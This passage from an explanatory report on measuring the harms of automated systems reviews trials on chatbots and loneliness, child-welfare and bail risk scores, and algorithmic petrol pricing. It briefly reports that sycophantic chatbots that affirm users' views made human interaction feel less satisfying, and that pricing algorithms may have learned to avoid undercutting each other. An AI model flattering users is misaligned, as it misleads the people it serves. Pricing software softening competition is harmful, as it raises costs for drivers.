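Zhao and colleagues designed the trial to detect an effect of 0.3 or more, three times the 0.10 they found. With the precision they achieved, an estimate had to reach about 0.09 to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.05, for example, the trial could have produced a significant result only by overestimating it. They also preregistered loneliness and emotional state as separate predictions, so they didn't correct for testing both. The simplest correction would raise the p-value for loneliness to about 0.056. The effect may still be real, but these limitations suggest that 0.10 is more likely to be too high than too low.

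As in the Facebook deactivation experiment, participants knew what they had given up, so their expectations could have affected the results. The comparison group, which gave up ChatGPT for one day, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because one day off is very different from fourteen. The lack of any effect on mood is some evidence against participants simply reporting that they felt better in general. But nearly every outcome, including the number of people participants met, was self-reported.

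At the follow-up, the two-week group reported using AI much less than the one-day group did (by 0.43 standard deviations), but ChatGPT's records for the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference. The records are too noisy to rule out a real reduction, and they cover only ChatGPT. If people immediately went back to using AI as much as before, the displacement theory doesn't easily explain why they remained less lonely.

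Dropout was uneven. In the two-week group 86 percent completed the final survey, compared with 74 percent of the one-day group, probably because the first group had $80 at stake. Suppose that those extra dropouts had stayed. They would have made up about 13.5 percent of the comparison group, so to cancel an effect of 0.10, their loneliness would have had to fall by

0.10 / 0.135 = 0.74

standard deviations more than that of the people who did stay. A difference that large over two weeks is hard to believe. But a difference of less than 0.1 would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant. Only 442 of the original 625 answered the follow-up (76 percent of one group and 66 percent of the other), so the figure of −0.16 is shakier than the earlier one. Its margin of error is also wide enough that the effect may not have grown at all.

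The trial also excluded people who wouldn't give up AI. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users, of whom 2,895 were willing to stop using AI for $40 a week. A student who feels unable to go two weeks without ChatGPT, or a lonely man who talks to it every night, would probably have refused. AI may affect these people most, for better or worse, and randomizing only willing users doesn't correct for their absence.

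Finally, giving up AI may not have the opposite effect of adopting it. If a friendship faded over three years because someone asked ChatGPT instead, a two-week break can't bring it back, and the trial understates the harm. The trial would overstate the harm if a break from any absorbing habit makes people more sociable for a while. And as in the Facebook experiment, everyone else kept using the product, so the colleagues whom participants asked for help may have been using ChatGPT themselves.

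### Trials that gave people a chatbot

Several researchers have instead given people a chatbot they didn't have before. The most favorable result comes from Julian De Freitas and colleagues in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024). In a week-long study, one group chatted with a friendly AI companion for 15 minutes a day and a control group only answered questions about loneliness. On a 100-point scale, the chat group's loneliness averaged 36.6 before each chat and 30.7 after, about 5 points below the control group.

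The results depend heavily on when participants answered the questions. The published coefficients imply that the control group averaged about 36, almost the same as the chatbot group before each chat. The chats did relieve loneliness, but the effect seems to have worn off by the next day. Dropout was also uneven in this study, at 23 percent of the chatbot group and 14 percent of the control group, although the results held when the analysis included the people who left.

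Studies that measured loneliness over a longer period mostly found no effect. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) assigned 296 first-semester university students to text a chatbot called Sam, text another student they didn't know, or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, according to UBC's account of the study, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Texting Sam improved students' mood in the moment but reduced loneliness no more than journaling did. The researchers stress that this isn't evidence of harm, and that more isolated people, such as the elderly, might gain more from a chatbot.

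*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared people who used Replika, a popular companion app, for ten minutes a day with people who played word games for the same amount of time. After three weeks, the groups didn't differ in loneliness or social health. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a longer, six-week study in which a companion app designed for wellness improved students' well-being relative to students who didn't get the app.

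These results don't contradict the deactivation trial as much as they may seem to. The Replika study ended with 155 people. With that many people split between two groups, a simple comparison would usually detect only effects of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed an effect of 0.10 in either direction. The treatments also differ. The Replika study added ten minutes of chat to people's evenings and didn't change the rest of their day, whereas Zhao and colleagues took away a tool that people had been using for work, shopping and everyday questions.

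The most precise trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), compared five versions of one chatbot with one another. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to produce versions ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for friendship. About 2,000 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. The warm versions had no discernible effect on emotional or social health compared with the cold ones. The interval for social health runs from −0.02 to 0.10 standard deviations, which rules out all but a trivial average harm from warmth over a month.

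The topic seemed to matter more than the warmth. People randomly assigned to discuss their feelings had slightly worse emotional health after a month than people assigned to discuss politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. This resembles the small difference for personal topics in the MIT and OpenAI trial. Kirk and colleagues suspect the gap reflects a missed benefit more than a harm, because the feelings group did about as well as a separate sample who had used the AI only once, while the politics group did better. This comparison is only suggestive, because people weren't randomly assigned to the separate sample.

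Some people can have a problem even when the average effect is zero. Kirk and colleagues also looked for participants who grew sadder each week about parting from the AI while enjoying it less, a pattern they regard as an early sign of dependency. Overall, 23 percent of participants showed this pattern. The warm versions produced one extra case for every 23 people who used them instead of the cold ones. The term for this figure, "number needed to harm", makes the effect sound more clinical than it is. The pattern isn't a diagnosis, since it comes from trends in people's ratings over a month.

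Chatbots that flatter people may also affect how those people feel about others. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Those who discussed personal matters with an AI that affirmed their views rated their satisfaction with social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with a neutral AI. They spent no less time with other people. Although the trial included a group without AI, this result compares two chatbots, so it can inform how companies design them but doesn't show whether people would be better off without them.

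### Why trials of this size can't detect rare severe harm

Kirk and colleagues mention lawsuits over the deaths of young chatbot users and reports of mental health crises. We can learn almost nothing from a trial of a few hundred or a few thousand people about whether chatbots cause such events. If a severe outcome happens to 1 person in 10,000, a group of 306 people would contain 0.03 cases on average. If a chatbot made the outcome ten times as common, the average would be 0.3, and most such trials would still record no cases. Seeing no cases among 306 people is compatible with a true rate of almost 1 in 100.

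Average loneliness scores don't help detect rare, severe harm either. If AI use made one person in 10,000 lonelier by three standard deviations and didn't affect anyone else, the average would rise by only 0.0003 standard deviations.

The number of people a trial needs in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the rate without the system and p₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. Their sum squared is 7.84. Suppose that a chatbot raises the rate of some severe outcome by a fifth, from 1.0 to 1.2 per 10,000 people (or from 10 to 12 per 100,000, which is the same thing). Then p₁ = 0.0001 and p₂ = 0.00012. The terms 1 − p₁ and 1 − p₂ are so close to 1 that they can be dropped, and the bracket comes to 0.00022:

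n = 7.84 × 0.00022 / 0.00002² = 4.3 million

Each group needs about 4.3 million people. Groups of that size would have about 431 cases without the chatbot and 517 with it, a difference of 86. Chance alone makes the difference between two such counts vary by about 31 (the square root of 431 + 517), so 86 is 2.8 times the noise, which matches 1.96 + 0.84. With 43,000 people in each group, one would expect about 4 cases without the chatbot and 5 with it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

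If an outcome is ten times as rare and rises by the same proportion, each group needs ten times as many people, or 43 million. Short trials also need larger groups. If 1.0 and 1.2 per 10,000 are rates per year, only about a twenty-sixth of a year's cases would occur during a two-week trial, so each group would need more than 110 million people.

Researchers can reduce these numbers by recruiting people at high risk. If the outcome would happen to 1 in 100 of them, detecting a 20% increase requires about 43,000 people in each group. That is still far more than in any trial described here, and an ethics board might reasonably refuse to let researchers give these people a chatbot they suspect is dangerous. Another option is to measure a more common warning sign, such as the dependency pattern that Kirk and colleagues found. This works only if a chatbot that increases the warning sign also increases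 the severe outcome, and checking that would require the same millions of people.

Working for an AI provider doesn't by itself give researchers a large enough sample. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, compared personalized and ordinary chatbots using 992 paid recruits over five days. Its sample was no larger than those in the academic studies. Only a provider's own rollout reaches the necessary size. A service with 100 million users could put 4.3 million in each group by giving a new version to about one user in 23 and temporarily withholding it from as many others.

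Even then, the company would need a way to count the outcome. It can see what people type, but not whether they end up in hospital, and a count of users who show signs of distress has no comparison group unless the company withheld something at random. These signs can also mislead, because if the new version gets people to talk more about their feelings, the company will find more signs of distress among those who have it, even if none of them are worse off.

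## Risk scores in child protection and courts: trials inside public agencies

In public agencies, unlike in the chatbot trials, the people who use the system are not the people it might harm. A social worker or judge sees a risk score, which is a computer's estimate of how likely some bad event is, and the score affects a family or defendant who may never learn that it exists. The software is simple by current standards, usually a formula fitted to old records, but researchers have tested a few of these scores in randomized trials on real cases.

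### From a phone call to an investigation

In one large Colorado county, a report of suspected child abuse or neglect usually starts with a call to a hotline. A team of about five social workers reviews the report the next weekday morning. One of them looks up a risk score from 1 to 20 for each child, and the team then decides whether to send an investigator. It sends one for about 30 percent of reports.

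The score estimates the chance that the agency will remove the child from home within two years. That chance is under 0.5 percent at a score of 1, 14 percent at 15 and 48 percent at 20. The developers fitted the model to about 500,000 past records. It relies mostly on the family's history with the agency and doesn't use the new allegation.

Critics of such tools predicted two main harms. A model trained on past decisions may reproduce the prejudices behind them and so widen racial disparities. It may also lead agencies to investigate families with a long record but no current problem, and an investigation can be intrusive and traumatic. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports that some American states have held back from using these tools because of worries about bias.

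Testing a risk model on old records can show whether its scores differ by race, but not whether the model causes harm, because scores affect people only when someone acts on them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) therefore argues for experiments and for evaluations of tools in actual use.

### The child protection trial

Grimon and Mills ran their trial in the Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022, with 4,681 children. When a household was first reported, they randomly assigned whether the team would see its scores. For the other households, the team saw the same screen without a score. Households kept their assignment if they were reported again. An earlier trial of a similar tool had randomized by team and day, so a team could use the tool for a family in the comparison group if that family was reported again.

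Workers didn't have to consult the score, but they recorded it in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it. The results show the effect of giving workers access to the score, including in cases where nobody looked at it.

The agency's records are a poor measure of harm here because the tool may change what the agency does and what it records. Grimon and Mills instead used statewide hospital records to count six kinds of visit that previous research links to maltreatment, such as those for injuries, drug exposure and emergencies that ordinary care would have prevented. They put the counts on a common scale and averaged them into a harm index. The counts start 30 days after a household's assignment because an investigator may send a child to a doctor.

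| Outcome | Without the score | Effect of access | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index (standard deviations) | 0 | −0.050 | 0.025 | 0.046 |
| Injury admissions per 100 children | 16.6 | −3.4 | 1.9 | 0.068 |
| High-priority admissions per 100 children | 54.3 | −6.9 | 4.3 | 0.112 |
| Visits with a maltreatment diagnosis per 100 children | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.585 |
| Share of children in the worst 1 percent of the index | 1.5% | −0.9 points | 0.3 | 0.004 |

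Injuries fell by 21 percent, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of about 43 percent to a rise of 2 percent. All six kinds of visit became less frequent, but one visit can count in several categories, so this is weaker evidence than six separate declines would be. Diagnosed maltreatment is the outcome closest to what the agency exists to prevent, but it is too rare for the trial to provide much evidence about it.

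Grimon and Mills also made some of their analysis choices late. Their entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2020), a public record of study plans, originally listed dozens of outcomes. They added the detailed hospital measures in September 2022, after the trial had ended but before they received the hospital data. They hadn't planned the index or the analysis of the worst 1 percent. Other ways of combining the visits give similar results, although the simplest, a count of distinct visits, has a p-value of 0.100. An earlier version of *Better Together?* reported a 29 percent fall in injuries. The score probably made children somewhat safer and is unlikely to have put them in much more danger, but the 21 percent estimate could easily change again in a larger trial.

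### Racial disparities in the trial

Among children with below-median scores, workers without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others. With the tool, the two rates were about the same. This result is the opposite of what critics feared, but the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children. The 60-point gap is probably a large overestimate, because the county investigates only 30 percent of reports and a gap that size would mean workers investigated nearly all the low-scoring Black children. Across all scores, access to the tool lowered the investigation rate for Black children by 13 points, but this estimate is also imprecise.

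The harm index also improved more for Black, Hispanic, poorer and female children, closing 50 to 80 percent of the gaps between them and other children, but the corrected changes are not statistically distinguishable from zero. In earlier drafts, Grimon and Mills reported them as highly significant because of an error in how they had used a statistical command, which they later found. The trial is decent evidence against a large increase in disparities by ethnicity, sex and income, but it is inconclusive for Black children.

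### Why workers chose better without following the score

Workers with the tool seem to have chosen different families to investigate within each level of risk. They did not investigate more families overall, or more families with high scores, than workers without it.

Part of the evidence comes from the 70 percent of children whom nobody investigated at first. Their harm index was 0.060 lower in the group with the tool (standard error 0.033). Since the agency did not initially investigate these children in either group, the difference suggests that workers with the tool were better at recognizing who was safe. But the difference could also have arisen if chance had put healthier children in the tool group. Investigators, who didn't normally see the score, found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited in the tool group and 6 percent in the other group. This helps to rule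 out that explanation, since a healthier group would not have had more injuries.

An average improvement of 0.050 is possible only if investigations are very effective. An improvement of 0.060 among 70 percent of children accounts for 0.7 × 0.060 = 0.042 of it. The remaining 0.008 must come from the investigated children, who would have to have done slightly better than those in the comparison group even though workers had now picked children in more danger. Investigations would have had to prevent nearly all of that extra harm. It seems unlikely that home visits could do this, which is another reason to suspect that the true effect is smaller.

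Grimon and Mills think the tool saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, leaving them more attention for the new allegation. In the teams' notes, the share of discussions that used words about timing, such as "new" and "prior", rose by 4.3 percentage points (p = 0.039), and references to siblings and custody rose by 4.1 points (p = 0.059). Seeing any number at all may also have reminded workers to think about the family's past.

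A worker can have good reasons to ignore a high score. The score predicts how likely a child is to end up in foster care, not whether another visit would help. The agency had also already investigated 30 percent of the highest-scoring children within the past year. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Triage Score* that knowing who is at high risk doesn't show how those people would respond to an intervention.

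### The Dane County trial

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) rates the risk that a person who has just been arrested will miss a court date or commit a new crime if released before trial. It uses the person's age and criminal history. A second formula, which each county adapts, turns the ratings into a recommendation to the judge. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the main choice is between cash bail, which the person must pay to get out, and a signature bond, which is only a written promise to return.

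From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff gave the judge the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) if the case number was even and withheld it if the number was odd. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, so prosecutors couldn't steer a case into either group, as Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. Judges moved modestly toward the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45 percent got a signature bond when the judge saw the PSA and 58 percent when the judge didn't. But new criminal activity was almost the same, at 28 percent of cases with the PSA and 27 percent without it. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial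 fairness didn't change significantly either.

Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA didn't separate risky people from safe ones very well in Dane County, and bail may hardly affect behavior. They estimate that only about 5 percent of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If so, moving 13 percent of a group from signature bonds to cash bail would prevent misconduct in about 0.65 percent of that group (5 percent of 13 percent), which is too small an effect for a trial of this size to detect.

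They conclude that the PSA "simply had no effect" and did no harm. This is reasonable for the averages, though a null result can't exclude a small effect. It's less clear for individuals. Because the judge saw their scores, some high-scoring people had to find money for bail and some low-scoring people were spared it. If bail deters almost nobody, the people who had to pay were worse off and the public gained very little.

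Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used interim data from the trial to test whether the PSA made the judge more accurate. The difficulty is that when a judge sets cash bail, nobody finds out how the person would have behaved on a signature bond. Randomization gets around this. Let S be the share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Each of them gets either a signature bond, correctly, or cash bail, needlessly:

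needless bail = S − correct signature bonds

Nobody knows S, but random assignment made it the same on average in both groups, so it cancels when one group's results are subtracted from the other's. The change in needless bail is therefore equal in size and opposite in sign to the change in correct signature bonds, which can be calculated from court records. The judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it (standard error 2.0), but the error rate did not improve.

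### Allegheny County before and after

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced its scores without randomizing them. The evidence from there compares outcomes before and after.

In 2020 the county began using a model to decide which homeless people most needed supportive housing. It replaced an interview that tended to give Black clients lower scores, and therefore lower priority. The new model scored Black and white clients similarly, and an independent review before its release had found that it worked consistently across racial groups. One would expect the gap in who got help to shrink. Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, found no good evidence that it did, in 6,542 assessments of single adults:

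| Share enrolled in a housing program | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black clients | 14.5% | 19.5% | +5.0 |
| White clients | 17.6% | 23.3% | +5.7 |

The remaining gap seems to come from a backup survey for clients with too little data in the county's records. Staff used it for 24.5 percent of white clients and 11.8 percent of Black clients, and the higher of the two scores counted. Where the model's own score decided priority, the two groups got help at similar rates. Eligibility rules probably also matter, since more of the white clients were chronically homeless. The figures imply a margin of error of about 4 points on the change in the gap, so the gap could still have narrowed moderately. The county also introduced the model during the pandemic, which changed housing policy and who needed help.

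The county's family screening tool, in use since August 2016, resembles the Colorado one, except that a very high score makes an investigation the default. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) calculated that the score alone would have sent investigators to 67.9 percent of Black children and 50.0 percent of white children, a gap of 17.9 points. When workers decided with the tool's help, the gap was 7.1 points. The paper repeated an earlier analysis with corrected data from the county. The result on disparities held, but the corrected data did not support the original finding that the score was more accurate than the workers.

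The racial gap was 7.8 points before the tool was introduced, so it was about the same whether workers used the tool or decided alone. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) finds a clearer improvement over a longer period, from 2010 to 2020. The tool reduced the gap in investigations by 3.3 points, from about 11, and the gap in removals from home by 1.7 points, or 48 percent.

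For removals, the study also used a comparison group of abuse allegations that state law requires the county to investigate whatever the score. This makes the result more credible than a plain before-after comparison. However, it estimates how the tool affected Black children relative to white children, so it would not show whether both groups became better or worse off. Two of the three authors also helped develop the tool. The improvement came mostly from high-risk reports, where the default left workers the least discretion. This suggests that it came at least as much from the tool correcting workers' decisions as from workers correcting its recommendations.

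### The tool and its users together

Testing a model can reveal little about its effects, as shown by comparing decisions made without a score, by the score alone and by people who saw the score. The Dane County row uses the interim data. The Utah row comes from a sister trial of the PSA with 9,855 cases in four counties, which Imai and colleagues analyze in *Triage Score*.

| Outcome | People without the score | Score alone | People with the score |
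|---|---|---|---|
| Black-white gap in investigations, Allegheny (points) | 7.8 | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| Cash bail, Dane County | 25% | 36% | 26% |
| Release without cash bail, Utah | 18% | 65% | 24% |

Someone who tested only the Allegheny score would have predicted that the racial gap would more than double, but it narrowed slightly. The calculation is somewhat unfair to the score, because the cutoff used would also have led to more children being investigated overall than under the workers' decisions. Rittenhouse and colleagues call a similar exercise "purely theoretical" because the county never meant the tool to work without people, but an audit of the model alone is the same kind of exercise.

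The two PSA rows show the opposite problem. The recommendations were harsher than the judge's own decisions in Dane County and far more lenient than the judges' in Utah, so the same score could push decisions in either direction. In both places, judges moved only a small part of the way toward the recommendations. The harm or benefit therefore depends on both the tool and its users, and a county with different judges may get a different effect from the same software.

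In Colorado, the law did not allow the score alone to decide, so Grimon and Mills estimated the outcome of letting it do so, using assumptions that favored the score. Children did slightly better when workers had the final say, but the difference was well within the margin of error, so the result doesn't show that people with a tool always do better than the tool alone.

### Where the trials could mislead

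Each trial took place in an unusual setting. The Colorado county is richer than average and 92 percent white. Its workers make decisions in teams, and the county had trained them on what the score leaves out. An overworked screener deciding alone in another county might simply follow the score.

Interference is also possible, because the same people handled cases with and without a score. If they applied what they learned from the tool to the other families, the trial understates the tool's effect. They could carry over bad habits too, so a trial could miss a tool that slowly makes its users more prejudiced. Grimon and Mills found similar effects in the first three quarters of their trial, which is mild evidence against learning, but the margins of error are wide. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) explores the wider problem that a trial's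 design can change how judges behave. It divides the Dane County cases among simulated judges and tracks how the estimated effect shifts.

Official records can mislead even in a well-run trial. People can't commit new crimes in the community while they are in jail, so a score that led judges to jail more people could appear to improve their behavior. New arrests also depend on where the police look for crime. In Colorado, the agency's own data showed no significant change in repeat reports or removals, so the trial would have looked like a failure without hospital records. But hospital records don't capture the distress that a needless investigation causes a family. The trial showed that the number of investigations didn't rise, but it didn't show how much harm each one did.

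### Whether it is right to randomize

When a lottery decides who gets a risk score, two similar defendants may get different bail because one has an even case number. The people affected are often poor or in crisis, and they can't take their case to another agency. Asking for consent may not be possible. In Colorado, families the agency decides not to investigate often never learn that anyone reported them, and a consent form would tell them. Dane County did tell defendants they were in a study, according to Law360, and Harvard's ethics board approved the trial.

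The case for randomizing is that nobody knew whether these scores would help or hurt. A person still made every decision, and people in the comparison group were treated as everyone had been before. The usual alternative is to use an untested score for everybody, which exposes more people to any harm and makes that harm harder to detect. Randomizing can still leave one group worse off. If the Colorado estimates are right, about 20 more children in the comparison group would have avoided the worst 1 percent of harm had their teams seen the score. A dangerous tool would instead have harmed children whose teams did see it.

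This justification depends on the agency using what it learns. Dane County began providing the PSA in all eligible cases in January 2020, as Clark-Bernhardt (2019) had announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*. The final results arrived four years later. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* reports that the score brought none of the hoped-for improvements, but announces no decision on whether to keep it.

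## Pricing software at German petrol stations: harm that spreads through a market

The effect of pricing software on a petrol station's customers may depend on whether the station across the road uses it too, whereas a risk score mainly affects the family or defendant it describes. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied software that sets petrol prices in Germany. They found that it raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it.

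The software uses a station's costs, sales and competitors' prices to set new prices through the day. Vendors told their customers that most stations let it run without human intervention. It became widely available in Germany in 2017. Price data for the German market are unusually good because, since 2013, stations have had to report every price change to a government office almost immediately, and drivers can look the prices up in an app. An earlier draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) covers 16,027 stations from 2016 to 2018. Its outcome measure is the margin, which is the pump price without value-added tax minus the regional wholesale price.

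However, nobody outside the firms knew which stations used the software.

### Working out which stations had adopted

Assad and colleagues inferred adoption from how each station's prices behaved. They tracked four markers: how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to a competitor's change, and how strongly its prices responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. An article by two of the four authors, also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), summarizes the version that the journal accepted.

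For each marker at each station, the researchers tested every week as a possible turning point, known as a structural break. They kept the week where splitting the data improved the fit most. A single break could have many causes, such as a new manager, so they counted a station as an adopter only if at least two of its breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations met this test. Most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when the vendors' material suggests the software became widely available. The timing is some evidence that the method finds adopters, although a chain that overhauled its pricing by hand that summer would show much the same pattern.

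### Brand headquarters as an instrument

The next step was to compare the change in margins at adopting stations with the change at the others. But stations choose whether to adopt, and a manager might buy the software because a new competitor has just opened nearby and margins are about to fall. The comparison would then hide some or all of the increase in margins that the software caused.

An instrument is something that affects whether a station adopts pricing software but has no other connection with its margins. The offer in a randomized trial is the ideal instrument, because chance decides who gets it. Assad and colleagues instead used decisions made at brand headquarters. Brands make deals with technology companies and give their stations training and subsidies, but station owners often pay much of the cost themselves. When Mobil introduced contactless payment in the United States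 in 1997, for example, a new pump cost up to $17,000 and the company's rebate was $1,000. A station's chance of adopting new technology therefore depends partly on its brand, and the brand's decisions probably don't depend on whether one station has a new competitor.

The researchers divide the difference in margins by the difference in adoption, just as one would to turn an effect of access into an effect on users. Suppose margins rise by 0.6 cents per litre more at brands that back the software than at other brands, and adoption is 40 percentage points higher there. The estimated effect is then 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 cents per litre for the stations that adopted because their brand backed the software.

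This approach works only if headquarters' support changes whether stations adopt the software, which researchers can check. They also have to assume that margins at the brands backing the software would not have risen anyway, and that the support affects a station's margin only through that station's use of the software. Economists call this second assumption the exclusion restriction. No test can fully confirm either assumption.

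Headquarters didn't disclose their decisions either. The team used the share of a brand's stations that seemed to have adopted as a stand-in.

### The results, and how they changed between versions

In the accepted version of the paper, adopting pricing software raised margins by roughly 15 percent on average. In markets of two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40 percent when all the stations adopted it, compared with markets where none did. Margins didn't rise when only some of the stations adopted it.

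Many readers know the study through older figures from the working paper that Assad and the same co-authors released in 2020. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 AI safety report, cites those figures.

| Version | Stations counted as adopters | Average rise in margins | Rise if only some stations in a small market adopt | Rise if all adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 working paper | | 9% (outside monopoly markets) | none | 28% (two stations) |
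| 2021 draft | about 30% | 9% | none | 38% (two stations) |
| Accepted version | about 20% | about 15% | none | almost 40% (two or three stations) |

The pattern is the same in every version, but the size of the increase differs, probably partly because the team changed the markers that determined which stations counted as adopters. The 2021 draft used three markers, and one of them, the average size of a price change, is not among the four used later. The notice for a webinar that Ershov gave after publication, MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), gives another figure for small markets, 30 percent. An increase of about a third is a fair summary, but the exact number isn't reliable.

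In the 2021 draft, pump prices rose by 4 cents per litre when both stations in a two-station market adopted pricing software. That adds €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

### Why weaker competition is the best explanation

Margins did not rise at stations that adopted the software but had no local competitor, or at those whose competitor still set its prices by hand. Both kinds of station could have benefited as much as any other if the software raised margins without weakening competition, for example by following wholesale costs more closely or predicting when drivers will pay more. In the 2021 draft, the highest prices charged by stations without competitors fell after they adopted the software.

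Once all the stations in a market had the software, a station was more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately with its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This takes away the reason to cut prices, because a station that undercuts its neighbor normally wins customers only until the neighbor reacts. If the neighbor reacts within minutes, the station gains hardly any customers and ends up selling at a lower price.

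This doesn't show that stations agreed to keep prices high. Assad and colleagues say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior by any brand or software company in the study. They also couldn't tell whether competing stations had bought the same product or different ones. If they had bought the same one, the vendor might have coordinated their prices.

It's less clear how the software came to have this effect. In the 2021 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which the team took as a sign that the algorithms were learning not to undercut each other. Frick (2026) points out in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* that the algorithms in the best-known simulations needed about a million rounds of pricing to learn this. German stations changed their prices about once an hour, so a million rounds would take more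 than a century. Frick tested more modern algorithms, which could learn this in 50,000 rounds, or about six years. Even then, they learned to make undercutting unprofitable in only 36 percent of simulations.

Commercial software starts ahead of these simulated algorithms because it first trains on past data. It could instead follow a simple rule of immediately matching every price cut, which would need no learning. The estimated harm to drivers is the same under either explanation, but a regulator would need to know which is right before deciding what to prohibit.

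### What a trial of individual stations would have found

If one station's software can change the effect of another's, two potential outcomes per station are no longer enough. Write Y(own, competitor) for a station's margin in a two-station market, with 1 for software and 0 for none. The 2021 draft's estimates imply roughly these values, in cents per litre:

| | Competitor without software | Competitor with software |
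|---|---|---|
| Station without software | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Station with software | 8.4 | 11.6 |

The draft found no change in a market's average margin when one station adopted, and the table assumes that neither station's own margin changed.

Suppose a regulator had run a randomized trial that gave the software to one station in each market. The trial would compare Y(1,0) with Y(0,1), and the estimated effect would be 8.4 − 8.4 = 0. The randomization would be sound, and a larger sample wouldn't correct the estimate. The regulator would conclude that the software was harmless, even though margins would rise by 38 percent in every two-station market where both stations bought it.

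Tossing a coin for each station separately would do somewhat better. Half of the stations with software would have a competitor that also had it, so margins at stations with software would average (8.4 + 11.6)/2 = 10.0 cents. Stations without it would average 8.4 cents. The estimate would be 1.6 cents, half of the 3.2 cents that a full release adds. If only one station in ten got the software, as in a cautious early test, the estimate would be 0.32 cents, a tenth of the full effect.

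The remedy is to randomize whole markets, so that either every station in a market gets the software or none does. Comparing Y(1,1) with Y(0,0) then gives the full 3.2 cents. Assad and colleagues made the same comparison, without random assignment, between markets where all stations had adopted the software and markets where none had.

Randomizing whole markets usually requires a larger sample, because stations in the same market have similar margins and a second one adds little new information. To detect an effect of a given size, the number of stations has to grow by a factor of

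1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of stations per market and ρ is the correlation between the margins of stations in the same market. With two stations and a correlation of 0.8, the factor is 1.8. With 20 stations per town and a correlation of 0.5, it is 10.5.

For these petrol stations, though, a trial that randomizes whole two-station markets would need fewer stations than one that randomizes each station separately. Randomizing stations separately means detecting an effect of 1.6 cents instead of 3.2, and halving the effect quadruples the sample needed. Randomizing markets takes 1.8 times as many stations to detect an effect of the same size, so the market trial would need only 1.8 / 4 = 0.45 times as many stations.

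It can be hard to say where a market ends. The 2021 draft treats each ZIP code as a market, but drivers can cross into the next one to fill up. If higher prices in one area let stations in neighboring areas charge more too, the comparison understates the harm. For a product sold online to a whole country, there may be only one market and nothing to compare it with.

### How far the adoption data and the instrument can be trusted

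Even basic facts about adoption are in dispute. A German trade magazine reported in December 2017 that software from a2i Systems, a Danish company, had been available to German stations since that summer. Harrington (2024) writes that German stations adopted it widely. But a2i told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active in Germany.

The break test must have misclassified some stations. A station that adopted before 2016 counts as a non-adopter because its data show no break. Assad and colleagues note that this would make their station-level estimates too low if early adopters had higher margins. Missed adopters can also make an estimate based on an instrument too high. In the invented example, the true difference in adoption between brands was 40 points. If the test misses a quarter of adopters at every brand, the measured difference is 30 points, and the estimate becomes 0.6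 / 0.3 = 2 cents instead of 1.5. Random errors like these can exaggerate an effect only if there is one.

*Staggered Adoption DiD Designs with Misclassification and Anticipation* (Augustin, Gutknecht and Liu, 2025) shows that errors in the data on who adopted, or when, bias even the newer estimators for staggered rollouts. If a station's recorded adoption date is too late, some months with the software are counted in the "before" period. The paper offers corrections, but they require a good idea of how common the errors are and when they occur.

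A bigger worry is that the instrument comes from the same break test as the adoption data. Suppose a brand's headquarters decided in mid-2017 to change prices more often and aim for higher margins, without buying any software. Many of its stations would show breaks that summer, the brand would appear to strongly support the software, and its margins would rise. The analysis would wrongly attribute the increase to the software.

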